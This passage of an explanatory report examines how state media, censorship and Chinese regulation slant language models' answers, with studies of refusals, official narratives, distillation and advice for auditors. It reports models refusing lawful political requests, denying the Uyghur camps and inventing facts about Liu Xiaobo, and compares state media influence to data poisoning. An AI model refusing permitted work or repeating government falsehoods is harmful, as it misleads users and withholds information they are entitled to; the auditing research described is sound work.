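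This shows that ordinary questions can bring out the slant, but not how many people encounter it. The researchers estimated from a hand-coded sample that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat were about Chinese politics. In nearly half of those, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work. About 30% wanted information or an opinion. The slant in these texts could have a disproportionate effect, because other people may read them without knowing that a chatbot wrote them.

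### Thirty-seven countries

China might be unusual, so the researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries, such as Sweden, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Each country's own media probably supply most of the text in that language about its politics. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

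The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its national language was more favourable than the English one. Where the press was freest, the language made little difference, or the local answers were slightly less favourable. The researchers connect this to earlier work suggesting that competition between news outlets can increase demand for negative news.

Companies had largely retired the models in the paper by the time it appeared. Waight and colleagues reran the analysis with GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's latest model at the time, and the results in Good Authority show the same pattern across 38 countries. They also maintain a website with results for other recent models.

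The correlation could have other causes, since countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer and have less text online, and models may handle their languages less well. If one of these factors made answers more favourable in general, the same pattern should appear in answers about other countries. When the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages, the correlation with press freedom mostly disappeared. China was a partial exception, since answers about it were somewhat more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

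The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual politicians, particularly with Claude. The researchers think this reflects Claude's reluctance to judge political figures. Another possible reason is that the questions covered opposition leaders as well as those in power, and state-controlled media rarely praise the opposition.

People in unfree countries may also write more favorably about their governments than people elsewhere, out of conviction or fear. Praise written out of fear is still a result of state control, but it need not come from state media. The study cannot separate the effect of such writing from that of state media. It also leaves out Russia, probably because too many Russian speakers live in other countries, so it has no estimate for Russian, the language with the worst results in the audit of Latvia's election.

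### Censorship, paywalls and scarce text

A government can gain influence over training data without publishing anything new. Suppose crawlers can reach 100 pages in Norvian about the war with Kelmark, of which 60 repeat the official account and 40 are independent. Censors then take down 30 of the independent pages, and another 5 go behind a paywall. Pages repeating the official account now make up 60 of the 65 that crawlers can still reach, so their share has risen from 60% to 92%.

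Censorship and paywalls thus both shift the mix of text toward state media, even though newspapers that charge readers don't intend this. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned media have escaped the financial pressure that led many independent outlets to charge. Some publishers are also suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this on the real web. They collected 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl that developers use for pretraining. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but used an outside database to separate them from outlets whose content a government controls. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

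The increase came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In late 2024, the number from independent broadcasters fell to a fraction of what it had been. The researchers attribute this drop to publishers telling crawlers not to collect their pages.

The figure of 93% sounds more alarming than it is, because state media of all kinds made up only 0.36% of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the percentages gives each group's share of all English pages:

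- Controlled outlets: from about 0.14% to 0.18%.
- Independent public broadcasters: from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

Government-controlled news hardly grew as a share of the English web, while the public broadcasters nearly vanished from the dataset. These figures exclude private newspapers. The start and end points also depend on how one classifies the outlets. Li and colleagues applied labels from 2025 to every year, but with labels from 2022 the rise is from 33% to 82%.

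In languages with less text online, state media make up much more of the total:

| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

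A high share does not have to mean a slant towards a government, as Norwegian and Gaelic show. The government that controls an outlet can also be from outside the country where the language is spoken. Since 2025, the database has classed the US agency behind Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe as controlled, so some of the Uyghur and Belarusian pages may come from broadcasters critical of Beijing or Minsk.

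The 0.2% of Chinese pages supplied by state media and the 1.64% in CulturaX measure different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the state outlets' own websites, whereas the CulturaX study counted state wording wherever it appeared. In CulturaX, 12% of the matches were on known government and news sites, which comes to about 0.2% of the Chinese documents. The two results agree partly by luck, since the teams used different datasets and lists of sites, but the agreement fits the idea that most official wording reaches models second-hand.

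Governments can also influence what people abroad read about them by publishing in English. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state media with 4,066 from Ukrainian state media. The Russian outlets describe Crimea as having "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian ones write that Russia annexed it. Both sets of articles are presumably meant for human readers abroad, but if a model were trained on them, its training data would contain the Russian description far more often. Private and foreign media would make up some of the difference.

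### The same imbalance in retrieval

As the Latvian audit found, the language of a question also affects which pages a chatbot retrieves. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) examined logs of real users' conversations with search chatbots. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to a country's news outlets when people asked in that country's own language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the gap.

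Chatbots cited state-controlled outlets about as often as the outlets' web traffic would predict, but cited commercial outlets of the same size only 61% as often as predicted. The apparent bias toward state media therefore looks more like a shortage of citations to other outlets. Crawler blocking or paywalls at commercial outlets could explain that shortage, but Carragher did not test this.

The evidence is thin, consisting of 2,961 citations from 16 countries. The preference was no longer statistically significant when Carragher gave each country equal weight, and it did not appear in a much larger dataset of English questions.

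Li and colleagues tested how reading state media changes a model's answers. They gave four models articles to read, then asked them which country owns each of 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. Wikipedia articles nearly always brought the answers closer to Wikipedia's own account of who controls the territory. State media articles moved the answers further from that account in eight of the 16 set-ups and closer in only two.

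The answers differed most between languages when a model read only the English-language state media of the country whose language the user wrote in. Giving it articles from all the countries with a claim made its answers more consistent, but these answers agreed least with Wikipedia, so consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate. The models tested were fairly old, the best being GPT-4o, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better.

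### Vaccine schedules

If composition bias comes from who publishes most of the text on a subject, it should also appear in subjects unrelated to propaganda. Waight and colleagues tested this with childhood vaccinations. Each country's health ministry publishes an official schedule, which clinics and parenting sites copy almost word for word. The schedule comes from the state, but it is not meant to make anyone admire the government.

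The researchers gathered 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, how old a child should be for a particular dose. For doses where the official advice differs from the American advice, GPT-4o gave the right national age about 8% of the time when 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and about 17% when 98% did. The larger the share of a language's speakers who live in one country, the more that country's institutions determine what a model learns in that language.

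The models still got the national schedule wrong far more often than right. In every language, their most common answer was the American schedule. Even where a country's advice differed, Claude Opus gave the American age 51% of the time and GPT-4 69%. Although no US agency set out to advise parents in Tajikistan, the models defaulted to the American schedule because English-language text about American vaccinations is so plentiful.

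The vaccine questions, unlike those about China, have correct answers, so the test shows that composition bias can produce factual errors as well as favourable opinions. It also shows that government influence can be welcome, since a parent in Tajikistan would be better off if the local health ministry had more effect on the model.

### Political text in English

English-language training data has a political slant too, though no ministry coordinated it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and used other models to label it. Most documents were not political. Among those that were, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the pretraining data. The ratio was higher in the post-training data, at 4.5 to 1 in one dataset and 6.3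 to 1 in another.

The researchers compared the positions in each dataset with those of the model trained on it, across eight issues such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the only model whose data they could follow through every stage, the slant was already in the same direction before post-training. This is some evidence against one rival explanation for the Chinese results, that political slant comes entirely from post-training, although it concerns a different kind of politics in a different language.

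The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on eight issues per model and the pretraining datasets agreed with one another even more closely than the models agreed with their data. A model would therefore probably correlate highly with a dataset it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that the data caused the models' positions. Llama's extra training on scripted news remains better evidence of cause, because the researchers changed the training text themselves.

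### Data poisoning without a poisoner

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence of state media on models has so far been unintentional, so their comparison with data poisoning is only partly apt. A poisoner chooses text for its effect on a model and has to get it past the training-data filters. A state news agency has been publishing for decades and other sites link to it, so filters may rate its articles as good-quality news.

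A government that censors can also remove pages that contradict its claims, at least within its own borders, while an outside propagandist can only add pages. This matters because the models Churina and colleagues trained mostly kept giving true answers until false text heavily outnumbered true text, although those experiments tested simple facts rather than opinions.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot on its subject, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers abroad. Companies, interest groups and religious denominations could also meet these conditions. A church that has published the same catechism for a century in a small language may have shaped what models write about its doctrine without anyone suspecting it of trying to.

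Some commentary on the *Nature* paper goes further than the evidence. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, tells readers to expect their chatbots to "parrot propaganda". The commercial models did reproduce official phrases, but only after the researchers had typed the first half. For ordinary use, the study found that answers in some languages are more favourable to a government than answers in English. Hendrix also writes that investments in state media are "paying dividends". Governments may be benefiting, and he adds that the researchers do not suspect direct manipulation, but governments paid for most of the state media articles to influence their own citizens.

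A model can also serve a government by refusing to answer. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a separate study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Refusals are harder than favourable answers to attribute to the mix of text on the web, because developers deliberately train models to decline some requests.

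A developer could remove the difference between languages by having the system translate every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove a visible symptom but leave institutions' influence on the training data in place. The answers would carry whatever slant the English text has, and auditors would lose the comparison between languages that revealed the problem in Chinese.

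## What happens when a government controls the developer?

The Chinese government can influence Chinese models through the news it publishes, but it can also tell the companies that build them what the answers must and must not contain. It does this openly, by law. Researchers have found that most Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics, leave out facts or repeat official positions more often than American models do. At least some of this behaviour is in the weights, so it reaches people abroad who download the models, even though the main regulation covers only services offered in China.

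### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 study by Pan and Xu in the journal PNAS Nexus, summarises the main provisions. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must, before launch, complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices the rest of the Chinese internet.

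Technical standards turn these phrases into a test that a company can pass or fail. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study from a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, describes TC260-003, issued in February 2024, and its successor, GB/T 45654-2025. A company has to submit 2,000 test questions, and its model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. The questions cover politics as well as other subjects, such as discrimination and intellectual property. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything. CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, in which case they can choose easy ones. Each company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

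The rules cover pretraining too. Companies must make sure their training data is lawful, and under TC260-003 they should not collect from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes banned political content. A foreign newspaper that often wrote about the Tiananmen massacre could fail that test even if everything it printed was true.

The CAC enforces these rules. In its account of a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, it said that the company BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had improved their software for blocking politically sensitive content. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered.

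### What the rules require of models used abroad

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. The Measures are therefore narrower than Pan and Xu's claim that every Chinese model needs government approval before release. Under the Measures alone, a company that published a model only for foreigners to download would not have to make it follow the Party's line. Other Chinese laws, or a phone call from an official, could still put pressure on the company.

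In practice, the large Chinese developers also want customers at home, and training a second model for foreigners would cost money. A foreigner who downloads the weights therefore probably gets a model that its developer trained with the Chinese test in mind. According to *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* (2026), developers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 9.5 million times in October and November 2025. They had built about 2,800 other models on Qwen, including one for legal research in Brazil and a chatbot for Ugandan languages.

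### Filters and weights

A company can restrict its chatbot with a filter, a separate program on its servers that blocks certain questions or answers. It can also train the model itself to avoid them. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter affects only the company's own service, while a restriction in the model's weights is copied along with the model.

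*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested how well models understand company reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions when accessed through its developer, Moonshot AI, but answered all 20 through another provider, so the refusals almost certainly came from Moonshot's filter rather than the model itself. Eight of the questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company. All three DeepSeek models in the test also refused questions about Moutai, apparently because its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another six of Kimi's refusals concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

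Other restrictions remain when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, cites research by Naseh and colleagues that found such restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 in several languages. But outside groups have changed R1's behaviour without retraining it from scratch, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). One group reported removing the parameters most closely associated with censorship, and said the altered model answered political questions and performed nearly as well on other tasks.

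### Refusals

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. The full list in their supplement includes the Tiananmen massacre, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and a boycott of *Kung Fu Panda 2*. They asked nearly every question in 100 separate conversations and counted refusals by searching short answers for phrases such as "I cannot".

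When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. The questions covered topics chosen largely because the Chinese government suppresses them, so these rates are much higher than a user with ordinary questions would see.

These habits might be composition bias from censored Chinese text, which should appear mainly when people ask in Chinese. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less on 30 milder questions, such as ones about Xi Jinping or China's charity law, so general caution or weak technology can't fully explain the refusals. Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one based on a version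 released before the Measures took effect. Pan and Xu suggest that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate, and they say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Liu and colleagues designed an experiment that rules out more of the innocent explanations. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in Beijing and Shanghai, in Washington and Atlanta, or in two invented cities, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the activity was in China. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it criticised the government, and they refused more even when the aim was to rally support for the government.

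Earlier research found the same priorities on Chinese social media, where censors leave up much criticism but remove posts that could lead people to act together. A developer that was merely cautious would have no reason to treat Beijing differently from Atlanta. The match with the censors' priorities is good evidence that the models' restrictions reflect the state's concerns, but it does not show whether regulation or the training text produced those restrictions.

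A cruder comparison by the same researchers was inconclusive. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But about 17 of the 70 possible ways to divide those eight models into two groups of four produced a difference at least that large.

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. They asked the models to write social media posts in English promoting 50 uncontroversial facts and 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The table shows the share of responses in which the model wrote the post without toning down the claim.

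| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70% | 83% |

Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer them, and Quelle and colleagues counted these as refusals. Kimi K3 complied with only about a third of the other 145 (about 48), so the filter is not the only restriction. Quelle and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining restriction came from the model's training and how much from other filtering.

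GLM 5.2 treated claims about China much as Google's model did, so a company can operate under Chinese rules and still release a model that writes freely about Tiananmen in English. GLM 5.2 might behave differently in Chinese, which the test did not include.

### Omissions and invented facts

A refusal at least makes it obvious that something is missing. Pan and Xu also looked for completely wrong answers, meaning those that left out every key part of the correct answer, and found three kinds. In one, the model disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. In another, the model avoided the subject. For example, it described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall.

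In the third, it made something up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Chinese officials probably didn't ask for that answer. More likely, the model had seen too little about Liu to answer correctly, so it guessed, which would make the error a by-product of censorship rather than a planted claim. In a test for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, three Chinese chatbots gave no information about Liu.

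About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6–10% for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were in the same range as OpenAI's models, at about 8%, though BaiChuan refused so often that it had fewer chances to make mistakes. Ordinary hallucination accounts for some of these errors, so only the excess in DeepSeek and Ernie Bot over OpenAI's models is evidence of control.

### Official narratives

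The most widely quoted figure on Chinese propaganda comes from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes the test as 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

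TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 went along with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. Even a fourfold difference can therefore involve small numbers. CAISI tested the downloaded weights on its own servers, so no filter at DeepSeek could have produced these answers.

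CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI. Its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) had reported two months earlier that American officials were scoring Chinese models against Beijing's talking points. CAISI decided which narratives counted as misleading, and it published no matching score for Washington's talking points. These are reasons to examine its list of narratives, but its result agrees with what Pan and Xu found using public questions.

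CAISI has also published results that make a Chinese model look better. In December 2025, it reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, scoring it by the average percentage of Party talking points it agreed with when asked about them. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI calls it "highly censored" in Chinese, though the score measures agreement rather than refusals. The 26% can't be compared with DeepSeek V3.1's 12% because CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September.

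The gap between languages could mean that Moonshot trained its model mainly for the tests it has to pass in China. Part of the gap may be composition bias, since American models also describe China more favourably when they answer in Chinese.

Some American commentary claims more than these results show. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for restrictions on Chinese models, says CAISI has found that they align more closely with the Party with every new release, in both English and Mandarin. But in December 2025, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested was still DeepSeek's R1 update from May, although CAISI had also tested newer ones.

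CAISI's reports on models released in 2026 cover this question less. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards against misuse. Neither gives a score for Party narratives. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on hacking.

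CEIAS tested four Chinese models from late 2025 and early 2026 for a different problem, the use of Chinese government phrasing in answers about other countries. It asked the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from cuisine to surveillance. When asked how Australia sees the international order, Kimi K2.5's answer began with Australia and then turned to China's pursuit of peace "under the leadership of the Communist Party". Kimi's English answers turned to China in this way about a third of the time on politically sensitive subjects, and DeepSeek V3.2's did so about a quarter of the time. Across all subjects and models, Chinese content substantially displaced the answer in 551 of 5,760 cases, just under 10%.

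CEIAS then repeated the questions in Mandarin. On the ten subjects with the worst results, the rates were:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The models' answers depended on the subject of the question, but not on whether the country was friendly to China. CEIAS suspects that the models react to topics such as human rights or political opposition wherever they come up. If a company trained its model to give safe answers about human rights in China, the model could easily give equally safe answers about Estonia, even if no official in Beijing had asked for that.

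Taiwan was an exception, because even questions about its food could produce a statement that it belongs to China. Of the 160 English answers about Taiwan, 81% contained substantial official content.

These rates are less certain than they look because CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and had Claude score the answers. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, and some hosts may add their own instructions. The scoring measured whether China had displaced the subject, not whether the answer was false. Much of the text that displaced the subject was slogans, such as "win-win cooperation", which are hard to call true or false.

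### Models derived from Chinese ones

A developer who wants a cheap, specialised model can download a Chinese one and fine-tune it, or use distillation, which means training a different model on text the Chinese model generates.

Research by CTGT, a San Francisco company, suggests that censorship does not always survive distillation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026, Semafor) describes how CTGT trained a smaller model on text written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the researchers asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence they existed. The new model replied that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it. AI models from four American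 companies judged the answers.

The headline goes too far, because CTGT did not undo anything in DeepSeek's model, which still denies the camps. CTGT used distillation, which trains a new model on another model's text without copying its weights. The new model's information about the camps could not have come from DeepSeek's denials, so it probably came from that model's earlier training. CTGT built the new model for financial work, and if most of the training text was about finance, it would have contained few of DeepSeek's political answers to imitate.

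That would also fit Naseh and colleagues' opposite finding that R1's censorship did carry over to models distilled from it. A student model trained on many of the teacher's evasive answers may well learn to evade. CTGT's result is therefore consistent with censorship in the weights that spreads through distillation only when the training text contains it, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's censorship is only in a filter. CTGT tested one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. It also sells distilled models, although these do not use Chinese models.

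Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so censorship should survive it more often. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* quotes a study by the China Media Project for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. The study tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models. None was completely free of what the study calls Chinese "information guidance". Some developers had reduced the restrictions through further training, but many others lack the expertise or don't know there is anything to remove.

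### Russia and the United States

Much less research exists on Russian models. Policy Genome's seven-question test on the war in Ukraine included Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex. Euronews reported that Alice mostly gave the Kremlin's account in Russian. When asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it first answered correctly, then replaced the answer with a refusal. This suggests a filter on Yandex's service. The answers in Russian could have come from the model's weights, from Russian news pages or from instructions, and seven questions are too few to tell.

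DeepSeek's answers in the same test were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers supported Kremlin talking points. Russian text on the web is a simpler explanation than Chinese regulation, which is an unlikely cause because it would not explain why the answers changed with the language.

The United States has tried to influence developers through what it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. A company that ignores the order can still sell its chatbot to everyone else. China's rules are stricter, because a company that fails the CAC's assessment cannot legally launch its service to the Chinese public. But a company that changes its model to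 win US federal contracts may well sell the same model abroad, and the officials who decide what counts as neutral can favour their own side.

None of the three governments needs to plant web pages for a crawler to find. Yandex is subject to Russian law, and its assistant mainly serves Russian speakers. The American order sets a condition for selling to the government and does not require a model to assert any particular false fact. China's rules come closest to planting false claims abroad, because a model that denies the Uyghur camps gives foreign users a false claim that suits the government. But the published rules restrict services in China and do not order companies to deceive people abroad. Some Chinese scholars and officials have spoken of using AI to gain "discourse power on the international stage", so they may welcome this effect, but that is not evidence that they ordered a particular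 answer.

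## What can an auditor learn by questioning a model?

An outside auditor can usually see only a chatbot's answers. Carefully chosen questions can still show whether the chatbot repeats a government's false claims more often than comparable false claims, and whether it finds them on the web, but not why the government published them. The audit described here needs only an ordinary account or paid access to an API, the interface programmers use to send questions to a model.

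### Choosing the questions

Suppose an auditor suspects that Norvia has been planting claims about its war with Kelmark. The auditor collects false claims from Norvian state outlets, such as the capture of Ostrelka, and turns each into a question. The auditor should also include questions drawn from ordinary news about the war, as in Greene and Shapiro's audit, because propaganda questions alone cannot show what most users would encounter. Fixing the selection rules before seeing any answers stops the auditor from keeping only the questions that chatbots get wrong.

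An auditor needs to ask about each claim in at least two wordings. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a study of Russian propaganda in search results, paired "Western sanctions are ruining Europe's economy" with the neutral "effects of Western sanctions on Europe's economy". *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) instead varied the user, with some questions written as if by a fact-checker and others as if by someone who believed the claim. If a chatbot repeats the Norvian claim only to users who seem to believe it, the wording of the question explains the repetition better than the amount of Norvian text on the web does.

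An auditor can measure agreeableness and plain error more directly by asking about invented claims. The auditor makes up a claim that another small Kelmark village was captured, checks that no web page mentions it, and asks about it in the same way. If the chatbot agrees, a planted page cannot be the reason, because nobody has published the claim.

The baseline rate at which models accept false claims can be high. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) added false details to questions about real news. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the four models tested, 20%. These rates come from 100 deliberately tricky English questions per model, so an auditor can't subtract them from the results of another audit. Each audit needs its own invented claims, as obscure and as plausible as the promoted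 ones. The auditor should also keep them private, because publishing them would put them on the web.

None of the thirteen questions in *LLMs grooming or data voids* was of this kind, which is one reason the paper could not fully rule out hallucination.

Control topics serve a similar purpose for slant and refusals. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about counterpart subjects. In one example, a leading model wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a similar one of Islam. The researchers scored helpfulness separately from framing because a model that hedges on everything looks perfectly balanced. In the Norvian audit, the auditor would ask the same questions about Norvia's army, Kelmark's army and armies not involved in the war. If the chatbot won't discuss any of these armies, its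 refusal to discuss Norvia's is poor evidence that Norvia controls the developer.

### Languages, repeats and versions

Native speakers should translate the questions so that clumsy translation does not cause differences between languages. If the Norvian claim appears only in answers to Norvian questions, composition bias becomes a more likely explanation. If a model gives the official line in every language while other companies' models do not, its developer's own choices become a more likely explanation. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a developer can also train a model mainly in one language.

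The auditor also needs to ask ordinary factual questions in each language, because a chatbot can be less accurate in one language for reasons unrelated to propaganda. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. The chatbots averaged 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

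The location a question is sent from can also affect the answer. Suzgun and colleagues sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have returned more English-language search results than users in India would get. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, the same English questions produced fewer links to Russian state-controlled sources when asked from Manchester than from Bern.

Asking once is not enough. When GDI asked Mistral's model eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, the wording changed every time and the answers fell into four categories:

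- no repetition of the claim, because the model found no evidence for it;
- the claim attributed to Russia's defence ministry, with a warning that such claims are sometimes exaggerated;
- the claim attributed to the ministry without a warning;
- the capture presented as a fact.

Mistral's answers varied enough that a journalist with one screenshot could have reported either that it resists Russian propaganda or that it spreads it. Some chatbots are more consistent than others. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, repeated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok differed on whether they supported the false claim in only 3–4% of comparisons, but Gemini's differed in 17%.

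Repeating a question shows how stable the answer is, but it is no substitute for testing more claims. All 34 Pravda links in that audit came from five of the thirteen questions, and for three of those five, Copilot supplied a link all eight times. Asking those three questions another hundred times would have produced many more links but almost no new information about other topics.

The auditor must also record which product gave each answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same prompt produced different answers through an API than in real users' sessions, because the apps personalise their answers. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) recommends testing without logging in where the chatbot allows it. Doing so excludes the account's history and custom instructions as the source of a claim. If a claim appears in the app but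 not through the API, the auditor should suspect the app's system prompt, search engine or filters before the model's weights.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that companies often update models silently, even when the name stays the same. An auditor who asks about promoted claims in March and control claims in May may therefore be comparing two different models. The auditor can avoid this by mixing the questions and asking them all over the same few days.

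### Web search and dates

The most useful single test is to turn web search off. If a chatbot repeats the claim about Ostrelka only when search is on, it probably got the claim from a page it retrieved. If it still repeats the claim with search off, the claim may come from the model's weights. Some apps don't let users turn search off, but through an API, search is usually a tool the programmer adds to the request, so the auditor can leave it out.

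A model that is allowed to search does not always do so. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, gave four models 288 questions that required recent information, and they searched for between 87.5% and 93.9% of them. The auditor therefore has to log whether each answer involved a search, or some answers from the model's weights will be counted as retrieved. On Kale's questions about older facts, search also turned between 22 and 33 correct answers per model into wrong ones, though it corrected roughly ten times as many.

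Even with good logs, comparing answers with search on and off does not fully isolate the effect of the pages available. *WildSEEK* (2026) found that turning search on also made models less likely to flatter or agree with the user. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models often answer from the short extracts in a list of search results without opening any page, so the page an auditor saves may not contain the wording the model used.

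With search off, a model may also guess an answer instead of recalling it. The models Suzgun and colleagues tested without search correctly answered 51–61% of questions about that day's American and Canadian news, although the events had happened after their training ended. Random guessing among five options would give 20%. The models had learned enough about the people and places involved to make good guesses, and a model could similarly guess that the stronger army has taken a village.

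Dates help to separate these possibilities if the auditor uses the right ones. Developers' cutoff dates can mean different things. According to *FinCutBench* (2026), Anthropic describes Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge as reliable up to February 2025 but dates its training data to July 2025. A false claim from April 2025 could therefore be in its weights. Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023. Its declared cutoff was July 2024, and the model's own answer was September 2021.

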